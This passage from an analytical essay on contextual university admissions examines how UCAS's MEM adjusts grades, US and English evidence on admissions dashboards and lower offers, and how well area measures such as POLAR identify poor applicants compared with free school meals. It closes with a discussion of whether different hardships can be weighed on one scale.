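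UCAS built the measure because single indicators missed some disadvantaged pupils. According to its technical report, *MEM* (2018), white boys who received free school meals and lived in neighbourhoods in the middle fifth for university participation were less likely to enter university than the average pupil from the bottom fifth. Universities would not usually regard those middle-fifth neighbourhoods as disadvantaged. The MEM also separates pupils more sharply than POLAR3 does. According to the summary report, *MEM* (2018), 12.2% of group 1 and 56.2% of group 5 entered university in 2017, a ratio of about 4.6, compared with 2.3 between the top and bottom POLAR3 fifths.

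UCAS chose predictors that should make no difference to a person's chances but do, which is close to Roemer's idea of a circumstance. Sex qualifies because girls are more likely than boys to go to university. A boy therefore counts as more disadvantaged than his twin sister at the same school, and he could receive a larger adjustment for the same grades. Many supporters of contextual admissions might not want to defend this result, although it follows from the definition.

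### From ABB to an adjusted grade

The second step adjusts the grades. UCAS finds the applicant's percentile among people with the same predicted chance of entering university, and then looks up which grades are at that percentile in the national population. If x is the actual result, F_d is the distribution of results among people with predicted chance d, and F is the national distribution, then

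adjusted result = F⁻¹(F_d(x)).

In UCAS's example, ABB puts a disadvantaged applicant at the 97th percentile of her group and an advantaged applicant at the 87th percentile of his. UCAS does not give the national grades at those percentiles, so suppose they are AAA at the 97th and BBB at the 87th. The disadvantaged applicant's ABB then becomes AAA. The advantaged applicant's ABB would fall to BBB, but UCAS applied only adjustments that raised a result, so he keeps ABB.

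UCAS bases the adjustment on the exact predicted chance rather than the five groups, so two people in group 1 can get different adjustments. Two equally disadvantaged people with different grades can also get different adjustments, because results are unevenly spread across the national population.

### Why some adjustments reached five grades

Some disadvantaged applicants gained as many as five grades, whereas Universities UK says that contextual offers are usually one or two grades below the standard offer. The adjustments were so large partly because UCAS, to simplify, treated every pupil who did not apply to university as having no qualifications.

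If 150 of 1,000 disadvantaged pupils apply, for example, the assumption puts all 150 above the other 850, so even the applicant with the worst grades is at about the 85th percentile. If 400 in every 1,000 pupils apply nationally, the 85th percentile is roughly the 150th best of those 400. The weakest applicant in the disadvantaged group is therefore given better grades than about 60% of all applicants.

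But some pupils who never apply have A levels. Suppose this applicant has lower grades than 100 of the 850 non-applicants in her group, and 100 of the 600 non-applicants nationally also have grades. She is now about 250th in her group, and the 250th best of the 500 pupils with grades nationally is only average among them. Her adjustment is now smaller, though still generous. The original five-grade adjustment therefore partly measures how few people from her background apply, and UCAS's data cannot show how much of it reflects a harder route to the same result.

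### What UCAS left out, and what it still supplies

The 2018 version of the MEM also used ethnic group and free school meals, but UCAS meant it only for statistics about large groups. The 2021 exercise concerned decisions about individuals, and UCAS left both out because the GDPR, a data protection law, restricts which characteristics it can use for that purpose. The GDPR gives special protection to data on ethnic origin, but free school meals were easier to include. UCAS's *Enhance contextual admissions with 2021 cycle MEM data* (2020) reports that UCAS had received permission to include them for the first time that summer. In *Enhance your contextual admissions this summer with MEM2021* (2021), UCAS offered universities a version that included them, months before the loans briefing.

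Leaving out ethnicity and free school meals changes who benefits. White pupils are less likely than others to go to university, so a model that included ethnicity would give a white boy a lower predicted chance, and a larger adjustment, than an Asian boy from the same street and type of school, whereas the 2021 model gives both the same adjustment. It also gives a poor boy the same adjustment as a richer one at the same address and type of school because it doesn't include free school meals. Any measure based on areas can produce this error.

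Universities received adjusted grades too, at least for a while. David Best, then UCAS's director of analysis, wrote in *The multiple equality measure* that in 2018, 13 universities had tested a service that supplied each applicant's MEM group and a grade profile adjusted for context. Twenty-five were using it the following year, and in October 2019 UCAS (2019) was offering it for the 2020 cycle. In the 2025 admissions cycle, UCAS still supplied MEM groups free of charge for the roughly 90% of applicants whose records it could link, but its list of data no longer included adjusted grades. The 2026 Universities UK guide describes the same data service but does not recommend the MEM as an indicator. UCAS may still supply it, but universities that follow the guide have little reason to choose it.

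### Do admissions officers decide differently?

Most of the evidence comes from the United States, and much of it from people who worked for the College Board. Michael Bastedo and Nicholas Bowman ran the simulation that led to the dashboard, with 311 admissions officers. Fuller information about the high school made officers 26–28% more likely to admit a low-income applicant. Officers who worked at the university they had attended were less likely to admit one. But the applicants were fictional, so the officers did not have to find housing or financial aid for them.

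Bastedo and colleagues then studied real applications at eight universities. Three of the study's seven authors worked in the College Board's research division. Officers re-read about 18,000 files from past years, mostly from applicants near the borderline, and the researchers chose at random which files included the dashboard. No officer re-read a file they had handled the first time.

When the officers re-read the files, they gave more weight to disadvantage than their offices had in the original decisions, whether or not they had the dashboard. In the original decisions, an applicant whose adversity index was 50 points higher than that of a similar applicant had odds of admission about 1.35 times as high. On re-reading, the figure was about 1.57 with the dashboard and 1.73 without it, and the difference between these two could be due to chance. The officers recommended fewer applicants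 overall, 41–43% compared with 48% in the original decisions, but those they favoured were more often from difficult places.

The researchers think that a short briefing on the dashboard had prompted officers to look for signs of hardship already in the file, such as a remark in a reference. If so, a university might get much of the benefit by telling its officers to look for these signs. But each officer read files with and without the dashboard, and at seven of the eight universities about three-quarters or more of the files included it. An officer who has just read many adversity scores will probably still think about adversity when the next file lacks one, so the study did not quite compare having a dashboard with having none. The officers also faced none of the consequences of their choices, such as spending on financial aid.

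The dashboard helped applicants who had done much better on the SAT than their schoolmates, if they came from schools that rarely sent anyone to the university. For them, each extra 100 points relative to the school raised the chance of a favourable recommendation by about 2 percentage points. It had no such effect for applicants from schools the officers knew. This supports the argument about familiarity, but the useful information was the comparison with schoolmates rather than the adversity index, which had no detectable effect on average and only a weak one at the four universities with the most holistic methods.

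Brookings' *Can better information on applicants’ backgrounds increase socioeconomic diversity at selective colleges?* summarises a larger study of real admissions decisions. Current or former College Board employees wrote both the article and the study. The study covered 3.7 million applicants to 43 selective colleges, over three admissions cycles before each college adopted Landscape (or the earlier dashboard) and one cycle after. Applicants from the most challenging backgrounds became 5 percentage points more likely to get in. That was a 25% rise, so their chance must have gone from about 20% to about 25%. The colleges admitted 8.7% more applicants from the third with the most challenging backgrounds and 2.4% fewer from the third with the least challenging.

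Enrolment did not change overall. If the colleges had previously admitted 200 of every 1,000 such applicants and enrolled 80, they now admitted 250 and still enrolled 80. The additional students went to other colleges or to none, most likely because of cost. At nine of the 43 colleges, enrolment among the most disadvantaged applicants rose by 4 to 10 points, and most of these colleges had also used Landscape when awarding scholarships. The study was not an experiment, and colleges that adopt such a tool may also be trying other ways to admit more poor students. The 5-point rise in admissions is therefore best interpreted as the combined effect of adopting Landscape and whatever else changed that year.

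### An English trial of lower offers

*Using UCAS MEM for Contextual Offers* (Harvey, Jong and Smith, 2025) studied a university that used the MEM directly. The paper describes this university only as mid-sized, mid-ranked and English, though two of the researchers were at the University of East Anglia. English universities make most offers before applicants have their results, so an offer states the grades the applicant must get. For entry in 2023, this university reduced the required grades for applicants in MEM groups 1 and 2, by two grades for A levels and one for BTECs, which are vocational qualifications. It did not advertise the scheme widely, and applicants could not find out their MEM group, so the lower offer came as a surprise. This helped the researchers because it meant the scheme had not changed who applied.

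The study compared the change in responses from the previous year in groups 1 and 2 with the change in the other groups. A lower offer made applicants about 13 percentage points less likely to decline it. Most of that change came from applicants who kept the university as their insurance choice, the fallback if they miss the grades for their first choice. The share who made it their first choice did not rise by a statistically significant amount, but the share who probably went on to study there rose by about 5 percentage points.

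That was too little to change the student body. Only 12% of the offers in the main analysis were contextual, so a 5-point increase among those applicants means about six extra students for every 1,000 offers. The proportion of new students from low-participation areas barely changed. The proportion who had received free school meals fell slightly, but the records may be unreliable, since the recorded share among eligible applicants jumped from 0.2% to 7.9% in a year. Two years of data were also too few to check whether the groups had been following parallel trends before the scheme began.

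The scheme mostly lowered offers for people who would have met the standard offer anyway. Most recipients were predicted to score at least two grades above the offer. The lower offer raised the chance of studying there by about 9 percentage points among applicants whose predicted grades were close to the offer or below it, but had no detectable effect on those predicted to do much better. Harvey and colleagues suggest focusing lower offers on applicants for whom the standard offer is ambitious, and telling people about the scheme before they apply. The second suggestion seems especially sensible, because a lower offer cannot encourage people to apply if they don't know about it.

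### Will adjusted applicants do worse?

The main objection to judging results against circumstances is that students admitted with lower grades will struggle. This raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether a disadvantaged student with ABB does as well at university as other students with ABB. The second is whether she does as well as students with AAA, as UCAS's adjustment would suggest if it were a prediction.

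Howell and colleagues tested the first question on American students who finished high school in 2017. They predicted students' first-year college grades from their high school grades and SAT scores, then compared the predictions with the grades they earned. Students from the most challenging tenth of neighbourhoods fell short of their predicted grades by less than 0.2 points, on a scale where the top grade is 4. Those from the least challenging tenth exceeded theirs by less than 0.1 points.

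A gap of 0.2 is roughly the difference between an average of 3.0 and 2.8, so the figures give little support to the alarming version of the objection. But they don't fit the supporters' view well either. If the same record were a sign of greater ability in disadvantaged students, those students should have done better than predicted, and on average they did slightly worse. Howell and colleagues mention paid work and insecure food and housing as possible reasons, but lack the data to test them. The figures cover all students from these neighbourhoods who went to college, and most of them would have got in without any context score.

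This result also may not apply directly to Britain. American high school teachers grade their own pupils, partly by comparison with classmates, so the grades already include some adjustment for context. A levels are national exams marked to a common standard, so a correction for circumstances could add more to an A-level result than to an American school record.

Bastedo, Umbricht and colleagues, in *How Well Do Contextualized Admissions Measures Predict Success for Low-Income Students, Women*, tested a measure closer to Roemer's ranking. They followed 77,804 students from public high schools to the 15 public universities of one Midwestern state, and measured how far each student's grades were above or below the median at their high school. Among recipients of Pell grants, the federal aid for low-income students, those who stood one standard deviation higher in their school had first-year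 college grades about 0.4 points higher. Students' standing in their school accounted for 18% of the variation in college grades, while their unadjusted school grades accounted for 23%, so a university that replaced grades with standing would predict a little less well. The researchers did not set out to show that either measure was better, and a university can use both.

They also describe an earlier study of Texas, which guarantees the top pupils of every high school places at its public universities. Black and Hispanic students from the top tenth of poor schools entered the University of Texas at Austin with lower test scores than classmates from wealthy schools who had ranked lower in high school, but they earned similar or better college grades. A selector who relied on test scores would have chosen the wrong students. The study is probably the best American evidence for judging results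 in context.

The British evidence is more limited. Harvey and colleagues cite four studies, published between 2011 and 2017, to support the claim that disadvantaged students admitted with lower grades do as well as their more privileged peers, or better. Each study covers a single university. Vikki Boliver, Stephen Gorard and Nadia Siddiqui, whom Harvey and colleagues also quote, were less optimistic in 2021. They warned of "a modest reduction in rates of degree completion" and a larger fall in the share of good degrees, but added that extra support could reduce both risks.

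Newer British work has not settled the matter. The trial by Harvey and colleagues followed applicants only as far as enrolment. Among applicants with lower offers, 53% got at least the grades they needed, compared with 38% of those with standard offers, which is unsurprising because they needed lower grades. In its 2026 guide, Universities UK tells universities to track whether students admitted with lower offers stay, finish and get good degrees, but it reports no results. The guide also says that the further a university lowers its requirements, the more academic support it should give the student, and that some courses may not be able to lower them in key subjects such as maths.

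Some supporters would reply that the adjustment is meant to reward effort, not to predict results. Under Roemer's rule, a student who made more of a bad start could deserve a place even if she will graduate with a slightly lower mark than the person she displaced. This position is coherent, but a university that holds it should not also promise that its contextual students will outperform their grades. On present evidence, a reduction of one or two grades is defensible either as a reward for effort or as a prediction, at least if the student also receives support. Nobody has shown that a student whose results UCAS's formula raised by five grades would do as well as her adjusted grades suggest.

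## The view that the person should be measured, not the neighbourhood

Many British universities that judge applicants' results against their circumstances have relied on postcodes to assess those circumstances. Some committed supporters of contextual admissions think this defeats the purpose. Boliver, Gorard and Siddiqui (2022) argue in *Who counts as socioeconomically disadvantaged for the purposes of widening access* that area-level measures leave out most poor applicants and favour many who are not poor. They want universities to use verified facts about each applicant's household, above all whether the applicant has received free school meals, which English schools provide to pupils whose families receive certain benefits and earn very little. Jerrim (2021), in *Measuring Disadvantage*, reached a similar conclusion for the Sutton Trust, a charity that campaigns for social mobility.

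### What the area measures record

POLAR and TUNDRA, the two measures these critics most dislike, describe university entry, not poverty. POLAR (Participation of Local Areas) sorts areas into fifths by the share of their young people who enter higher education by age 19, with the lowest rates in the bottom fifth. Areas in the latest version, POLAR4, have on average about 7,900 residents and about 85 people in each year group.

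TUNDRA (tracking under-representation by area) covers only England and follows individual pupils from mainstream state schools. England's higher education regulator, the Office for Students (2021), linked the records of pupils who completed their GCSEs, the exams taken at 16, between 2012 and 2016 to university records from when they were 18 or 19. Leaving out private schools can change an area's position, because a high rate of university entry among private pupils can hide a low rate among their neighbours at state schools.

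A poor area can still send many young people to university. Tower Hamlets and Hackney, two London boroughs, have the worst income deprivation among children in the country, according to the *English indices of deprivation 2025*. But the regulator, the Office for Students, acknowledges in its *Frequently asked questions about area-based measures (POLAR and TUNDRA)* that very few parts of London are in the bottom two fifths of either measure. It suggests that parents' education, good schools and nearby universities may explain this. A university that looks for applicants from POLAR's bottom fifth will therefore find hardly any poor Londoners.

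The Index of Multiple Deprivation comes closer to measuring poverty, since income and employment make up 45% of it. However, *English indices of deprivation 2025* uses "poverty" to mean a lack of money and "deprivation" to mean a lack of resources of any kind, so burglaries or bad housing can also move an area up the ranking. Each UK country has its own index, and universities cannot compare them directly. HESA, which publishes statistics on UK universities, points out in *Reaching out* that the indices also capture rural disadvantage poorly, probably because poor rural households live among richer ones.

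### How often the postcode is wrong

Boliver and colleagues tested these measures on the records of 1,138,954 pupils in England who finished their GCSE year in 2017 or 2018. Schools had recorded about 23% of these pupils as eligible for free school meals at some point in the previous six years. The researchers treated this group as certainly disadvantaged, because officials check the claims and the income limit is very low. About 70% of the group lived outside POLAR's bottom fifth. Around 60% of the pupils inside it had never been on free school meals, and TUNDRA did no better than POLAR.

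Suppose that 200 of 1,000 pupils are poor, and that a postcode flag marks 150 pupils, of whom 60 are poor. The flag misses 140 of the 200 poor pupils (70%), and 90 of the 150 pupils it marks (60%) are not poor. Choosing 150 pupils at random would find about 30 poor ones, so the flag finds twice as many as chance would. POLAR's actual advantage over chance was smaller. About 40% of the pupils in its bottom fifth had received free school meals, compared with 25% of all state school pupils.

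A university can extend its measure to the bottom two POLAR fifths, but the pupils this adds are even less likely to be poor. It then misses only half of the pupils who have been on free school meals, but 67% of those it marks have never had them. School measures have the same problem, since about 63% of pupils at schools with the lowest GCSE results had never received free school meals.

One objection is that this test takes free school meals as the standard, so no area measure could do better. Some pupils who never received free meals were also poor, which is why Boliver and colleagues call the 60% "possible" false positives, and the true figure must be lower.

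Jerrim avoids this problem by comparing every measure with income. He used the Millennium Cohort Study, in which the parents of 7,439 children in England reported their family's income six times while the children were between nine months and 14 years old. He tested how well each measure identified the fifth of children with the lowest long-run family income. The last column of the table gives his correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. The other two columns come from Boliver and colleagues. ACORN is a commercial classification of postcodes, which contain about 15 households each.

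| Measure | Pupils ever on free school meals whom it misses | Marked pupils never on free school meals | Correlation with long-run low income |
|---|---|---|---|
| TUNDRA, bottom fifth | 70% | about 60% | 0.17 |
| POLAR, bottom fifth | 70% | about 60% | 0.22 |
| Index of Multiple Deprivation, bottom fifth | 55% | about 50% | 0.47 |
| ACORN, two poorest categories | 28% | 57% | 0.56 |
| Time on free school meals | – | – | 0.69 |
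| Family income in a single year | – | – | 0.73 |

Time on free school meals identifies poor applicants almost as well as a year's income does. Its correlation with income across the whole range is only 0.44, because it doesn't distinguish middle-income families from rich ones, but a scheme for poor applicants hardly needs that distinction.

The Index of Multiple Deprivation is less inaccurate than its correlation suggests. Jerrim also looked for the cut-off on each measure that kept both kinds of error as low as possible. At those cut-offs, the index missed 27% of the poor children and time on free school meals missed 26%. The index wrongly marked 30% of the other children as poor, compared with 20% for time on free school meals. On his definition, 800 of every 1,000 children were not poor, so a university that switched from the index to time on free school meals would wrongly mark about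 80 fewer of them and still find about the same number of poor children.

POLAR missed 39% of the poor children, even though its best cut-off marked 54% of all children. (POLAR's other error rate, 48%, is almost certainly the share of non-poor children it marked. Jerrim describes it as the share of marked children who are not poor, but that share must be at least 63% if POLAR marked 54% of children and only 20% are poor.) These figures are strong evidence against using POLAR or TUNDRA to find poor applicants, and more moderate evidence against using the index.

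### Which mistake is worse

Boliver and colleagues regard false positives as worse than false negatives. They argue that a scheme that reaches only some poor applicants still does some good, while one that mostly helps comfortable applicants wastes money and produces statistics that exaggerate progress. Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle, writing about cash benefits, thought leaving out the poor should be the greater concern. The argument against false positives is most convincing for popular courses, where places are limited, and weaker for advice or open days, which cost little to extend.

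They also warn that a bad flag could reduce the share of poor students. This would happen if the people admitted through the scheme included a smaller proportion of poor students than the university already had. With POLAR's figures, about 40% of the marked pupils are poor, so the scheme would do harm only if more than 40% of the university's students were already poor. Few universities can be close to that. Jerrim quotes figures showing that only 10% of graduates who were the first in their family to go to university had been eligible for free school meals, and 2% of other graduates. The marked pupils who apply and get good grades are probably better off than the rest of their area, so the proportion of poor students among those admitted may be well below 40%. It would still have to fall a long way before the scheme did harm, so wasted effort is a more realistic worry.

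### From Arlington to Klamath Falls

A commentary from the Georgetown University Center on Education and the Workforce makes the same argument about the College Board's adversity score, using the author's son as an example. The family lived in Arlington, Virginia, where the median household income in their postcode was $106,830, then moved to Klamath Falls, Oregon, where the median was $33,604. The boy's parents and their income stayed the same, but he went from an ordinary middle-class child to one of the most privileged in town.

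*The Wall Street Journal* had asked the centre to estimate how many SAT points the adversity score might be worth. By that estimate, an SAT score of 1340 would gain about 11 points in Arlington and 120 in Klamath Falls. The author adds that the adversity score would disadvantage a poor family that had struggled to afford a home near a good school.

The centre calculated the 120 points itself, and an officer who read the rest of the file might notice that the family was well off. It is still a good example, but the author is less convincing when he concludes that his son's background "hasn't changed a bit". The boy had a new school and new neighbours, and there is good evidence that schools and neighbours affect how children turn out.

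### What a neighbourhood does to a child

Families choose where to live, so parents who move somewhere better may also differ from those who stay in other ways that help their children. An American housing experiment, Moving to Opportunity, avoided this problem by using a lottery to offer some families in public housing a voucher that required them to move to a low-poverty neighbourhood. Raj Chetty, an economist then at Harvard, and his colleagues found that their children grew up to earn significantly more than children whose families remained in public housing, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Where Poor Kids Grow Up Makes A Huge Difference* (2015). Howell and colleagues add that moving improved later outcomes only for children who moved before age 13.

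Chetty's team also studied families who moved between counties. They estimated that a child from a low-income family raised from birth in a county one standard deviation better earns about 10% more as an adult.

Two equally poor pupils may have faced different obstacles because they grew up in different neighbourhoods, but a university that knows only that both received free school meals will treat them alike. Neighbourhood is also a circumstance in Roemer's sense, since children don't choose it. On this view, a postcode records part of the disadvantage itself and is not only a poor proxy for family income.

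But the research only partly supports actual postcode scores. It mostly concerns poor children, so it doesn't show how much Klamath Falls would hold back a boy with prosperous parents. It also suggests that the effect of a place depends on how long a child has lived there and from what age. A score based on the applicant's current address ignores both, so a girl who arrived at 16 gets the same score as a neighbour who was born there.

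### The regulator's defence of POLAR

The Office for Students' *In praise of POLAR* argues that the Higher Education and Research Act 2017 requires the regulator to deal with under-representation in higher education, and that POLAR measures this directly. The regulator does not claim that POLAR finds poor people. About 26% of English pupils on free school meals entered higher education by age 19, the same rate as in POLAR's bottom fifth, but the bottom fifth contained over 30,000 more young people.

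It also gives the example of white boys who do not receive free school meals, only 35% of whom went on to higher education. About 40,000 of these boys lived in POLAR's bottom fifth, and their entry rate was nearly 30 percentage points lower than that of the boys in the top fifth. A university that looked only at free school meals would treat the two groups as equally advantaged.

This is the best argument for POLAR, although the gap is less impressive than it looks. Areas are in the bottom fifth because few of their young people go to university, so a large gap between the fifths is built in. Part of the gap probably also reflects income differences among boys who are not on free school meals, who range from just above the income limit to very rich. As for the law, Boliver and colleagues point out that the Act mentions neither POLAR nor areas of low participation.

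The Office for Students says that universities should never use POLAR alone to assess an individual, yet it used POLAR to set its national targets. In 2017 the most selective English universities took five entrants from the areas with the highest participation for every one from the lowest, and the regulator wanted the ratio to fall to 3:1 by 2024–25 and 1:1 by 2038–39. Jerrim observes that such targets give a university a clear incentive to use POLAR when it chooses applicants. In 2017, 16 of the 25 highly selective universities with available data used POLAR as a contextual indicator.

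### What a university can find out about an applicant

Area measures have a practical advantage because almost everyone has a postcode and can give it without revealing anything sensitive. When Jerrim wrote his report, universities had no access to verified records of free school meals. UCAS began to supply them in August 2021, and Universities UK now lists them for state school applicants aged 18 and 19 from England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The objection that individual data are unavailable is therefore much weaker, at least for school leavers.

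Applicants still declare other facts about themselves, such as whether they have been in care, look after a relative, are refugees or have lost contact with their parents. Many universities also ask whether applicants are the first in their family to attend university, but this is a poor sign of hardship, because about 80% of young people in England have no parent with a degree. Applicants can also easily lie about it, because it is hard to prove that a parent has no degree.

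A university can check more if it is willing to intrude. Lady Margaret Hall, an Oxford college, runs a free foundation year for disadvantaged students. According to Boliver and colleagues, it asks for tax summaries and letters from parents' employers, and makes applicants agree to pay the full cost of the year if they have given false information. It is unclear whether this would work for hundreds of thousands of applicants. It would also be hard on applicants who have lost contact with their parents.

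### Whom free school meals miss

Free school meals also have serious gaps as a measure of poverty. *Registration for Free School Meals (FSM)*, a report by Campbell, Cooper and Joseph (2025) for the Education Policy Institute, used the same cohort study as Jerrim. It counted a child as poor if the family's income, adjusted for its size, was below 60% of the national median. At most ages, the majority of poor children were not entitled to free school meals, because the income limit was so low. For families on Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people, the limit was £7,400 a year in earnings.

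Other families were entitled but had not registered. Schools and councils told the researchers that some parents felt ashamed to apply, could not manage the English or the online form, or feared that a claim would damage their asylum case.

Among children registered for free school meals, 73% failed to get five good GCSEs including English and maths, compared with 57% of those who were entitled but not registered, 57% of other children in poverty, and 32% of children who were not poor. Registration identifies the group with the worst results, but a university that relied on it alone would make no allowance for many others who had also been held back.

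Registration also depends partly on place. An entitled child was more likely to be registered if more of her schoolmates were. Some councils use their own records to enrol families, while others wait for parents to apply. So even this individual-level measure partly reflects the school and the area, and its errors vary across the country.

The meaning of a free school meals record is also changing. From April 2018, pupils kept their free meals even if their parents' earnings rose above the limit. Campbell and colleagues report that the share of pupils registered for free meals rose from 14% to 25%. Boliver and colleagues used records that ended just as this protection began, so their assumption that free school meals produce hardly any false positives is less likely to hold for today's applicants.

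In September 2026 the government ended the protection and extended free meals to every household on Universal Credit. Its guidance, *Free school meals* (2026), keeps the £7,400 limit for "targeted" free school meals and puts the newly eligible pupils in a separate "expanded" category. Unless a university knows which category an applicant was in, the measure will soon cover a much broader group.

The government intends to stop relying on free school meals altogether when it allocates school funding. Chantler-Hicks, in *Income data to replace free school meals as trigger for disadvantage funding*, reports that it will use family income to distribute the pupil premium, worth almost £3 billion a year. NFER (2026), an education research body that had proposed an income-based measure, welcomed the government's plan to develop a new one. If officials can match pupils to their parents' income, universities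 will have a stronger case for requesting the same data, though nobody has promised it to them.

### How much a neighbourhood reveals about income

Area measures look better in American data. Howell and colleagues matched SAT takers to their parents' tax records. In the tenth of neighbourhoods that Landscape rated least challenging, more than 35% of SAT takers had parents in the top 5% of incomes, above $225,700. In the most challenging tenth, almost none did. Among students who applied for financial aid through a College Board form, parental income averaged $228,835 in the least challenging tenth and $47,687 in the most challenging.

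A college can therefore be confident that an applicant from the most challenging tenth is not rich, but it should be less confident that she is poor. Nearly 85% of these students' parents have incomes below $65,300, but that limit covers the bottom three-fifths of the income distribution, and English universities are usually looking for a much smaller group. The proportion below the limit rises steadily from the least challenging tenth to the most, so it must pass 50% somewhere in the middle. There, a college can learn almost nothing from the neighbourhood about which side of the limit a family is on.

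### The 2026 ranking of indicators

The Universities UK guide of July 2026 mostly favours individual measures. It rates individual indicators, including free school meals and time in care, as "high reliability" and data about schools as "moderate reliability". It calls area measures "contextually useful" and advises universities not to use school or area data in isolation. It recommends that universities combine indicators, draw them from verified national data where possible, and publish how they weight them.

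"Reliability" is a confusing word for what the guide ranks. Boliver and colleagues distinguish between validity, which is how well a measure captures what it is meant to capture, and reliability, which is how consistent and checkable it is. In their terms, a postcode is highly reliable because it always leads to the same value, but it is not a very valid sign of a family's circumstances. An applicant's statement that she looks after a sick parent is plainly relevant but hard to check, yet the guide puts such statements in its "high reliability" group alongside free school meals.

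Combining indicators involves the same trade-off between errors as setting a cut-off. As Jerrim points out, a university that helps anyone who meets at least one of several criteria will miss fewer poor applicants but include more who are not poor.

### Correcting for place or finding poor people

Much of this dispute is about what the measure is for. A university that wants to admit more poor students should look for applicants like a girl on free school meals whose family rents a small flat near an excellent school in a prosperous suburb. POLAR is a bad way to find her. If the university wants more students from places that rarely send any, it should look for applicants like a boy whose parents earn average wages in a town where few people go to university and the school cannot keep its maths teachers, and free school meals will not identify him.

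Boliver and her colleagues have the first aim, and the regulator has the second. The evidence that POLAR does not identify poor people therefore doesn't refute the regulator's position, but it is a good reason for universities not to count students from POLAR's bottom fifth as poor.

A university that wants to know how hard an applicant's grades were to get has a reason to consider both family and neighbourhood, though the neighbourhood may add little once the university knows about the family. Campbell and colleagues report that the Netherlands removed neighbourhood characteristics from its measure of school disadvantage after finding that they explained little more. But for England, Campbell and colleagues recommend developing a measure that combines free school meals with area deprivation, because free school meals alone leave out so many poor children. This supports using the postcode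 while the individual data are poor. If universities had several years of verified family income, they would need the postcode only to correct for the effects of the place itself.

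## The view that hardships cannot be put on a single scale

Suppose a university has all the verified information that Boliver and Jerrim want it to have, and one place left for two applicants with the same grades. One lost her father when she was 14, and the other grew up poor. To choose between them by disadvantage, the university must decide whether losing a parent is worse than growing up poor. If it uses a score, it must also decide by how much, because the score adds both hardships to everything else in the file. The weights work as exchange rates between hardships. Even equal weights, like those in Landscape, set a rate of one to one.

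Some critics think that no such rates exist. They argue that hardships differ in kind, so it is unclear how to compare a bereavement with poverty, even for one person. The same hardship can also affect people differently. A bereavement may hardly affect the schooling of a girl with a close family but wreck that of a girl without one. Even a table of weights that everyone accepted would give both girls the same number of points.

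### How weights pick the winner

The table shows three invented applicants with percentile scores for low income, crime and poor housing, where a higher number means more hardship. A comes from a very poor family in a safe area. B has moderate problems of all three kinds. C has a fairly comfortable home in one of the most violent places in the country.

| Applicant | Income | Crime | Housing | Equal weights | Income counted twice | Stretched ranks, equal weights |
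|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | 40 | 50 | **60** | 22.3 |
| B | 50 | 60 | 45 | **51.7** | 51.25 | 16.6 |
| C | 30 | 100 | 15 | 48.3 | 43.75 | **37.3** |

With equal weights, B is the most disadvantaged. If income counts twice, the totals are (90 + 90 + 20 + 40) / 4 = 60 for A and (50 + 50 + 60 + 45) / 4 = 51.25 for B, and A overtakes B. A smaller increase would also be enough, because A is 40 points worse off than B on income, while B is 40 points worse off on crime and 5 on housing. If crime and housing have equal weights, A scores higher than B once income counts for more than 45/40, or 1.125, times as much as either of them. It is hard to imagine evidence precise enough to show whether income should have a weight of 1 or 1.2.

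The last column keeps the weights equal but first stretches the ranks with the formula from the English Index of Multiple Deprivation. This moves C from last place to first. In the plain average, C's low values for income and housing had cancelled out its extreme exposure to crime. Stretching corrects for that, but it cannot restore the size of the gaps between places, which ranking discarded.

A designer can also change the weights by accident. Suppose the university adds a fourth item, receipt of a means-tested benefit, and A and B get the same percentiles on it as on income. Weighting the four items equally then gives the same totals as counting income twice. Landscape also had this kind of overlap, because the College Board counted crime twice and included several measures of low income.

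Overlap isn't always a mistake, though. Low income and receipt of a benefit are almost the same fact, but a poor family in a damp flat has two problems, even if the two usually occur together. A designer cannot tell from a correlation which case she has.

### Whether an exchange rate exists at all

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz gives a reason to doubt that the right weights exist and are just hard to find, as a supporter of scoring might argue. Suppose we compare the bereaved applicant with the poor one and cannot say that either had it worse. If their hardships were exactly equal, any small addition to one side would settle the question. But if we learn that the poor applicant also had a long bus ride to school, most of us still couldn't say who had it worse. So the hardships weren't equal, and on Raz's view they are incomparable. A score cannot represent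 this, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

John Broome, another philosopher, thinks that cases like this may show only that "worse" is vague, like "bald". Another possible explanation is that we don't know enough about the two lives to rank them. None of these explanations helps the designer much in close cases, because a university that prefers an applicant who scores 51.7 to one who scores 50 is relying on precision it doesn't have, whether the ranking is missing, vague or unknown.

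The economist Amartya Sen, whose work underlies much of modern poverty measurement, accepts that some comparisons have no answer but does not conclude that measurement is hopeless. In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992) he gives two reasons for accepting an incomplete ranking. Ideas such as well-being and inequality may be too ambiguous to rank everyone, and even where a complete ranking is possible in principle, we can act on the parts we have already worked out. If one person is worse off than another in every respect, we can rank them without weights. If people disagree about the exact weights but agree on a range, we can still rank any two people whose order is the same throughout that range. For A and B, agreement that income matters at least one and a half times as much as each of the other items would be enough to put A ahead.

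Sen also explains that two people on the same income can have very different lives, since a disabled person may need more money than others to live equally well. Asking people how they feel is not a reliable way to compare their hardship, because those who have been deprived for a long time often lower their expectations and report less distress than an outsider would expect.

Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit call the task of combining different disadvantages the indexing problem. In *Disadvantage* (2007) they argue that it is less serious in practice than it looks, because disadvantages cluster. Someone in poor health is more likely to be out of work, isolated and badly housed. If the same people come out worst off under every reasonable set of weights, a government can help them without settling which set is right. Wolff and de-Shalit call disadvantages that cause others "corrosive" and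 recommend that governments deal with those first.

This is persuasive for a government looking for its worst-off citizens, but it helps a selective university less. Applicants with good grades who are badly off in every way are rare, and many of the difficult choices are between people like A and B, whose hardships don't cluster. Corrosive disadvantages also make hardships harder to count. If a father's redundancy led to debt, an eviction and a change of school, a designer could count one hardship or four. Four seems right if the score is meant to reflect what the child went through, but it triples or quadruples the points for a single piece of bad luck.

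Sabina Alkire and James Foster are the best-known defenders of indexing. *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (2011) sets out their method, which uses two kinds of cut-off. One is the threshold below which a household counts as deprived on an indicator, and the other is the weighted share of deprivations at which it counts as poor. Their main argument against keeping the indicators separate is that separate figures don't show which households have several problems at once. If 30% of households lack schooling and 30% lack health insurance, these could be the same households or entirely different ones. This is a good reason to count deprivations household by household, but it doesn't justify any particular set of weights, which Alkire and Foster leave to whoever uses the method.

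### The childhood adversity count

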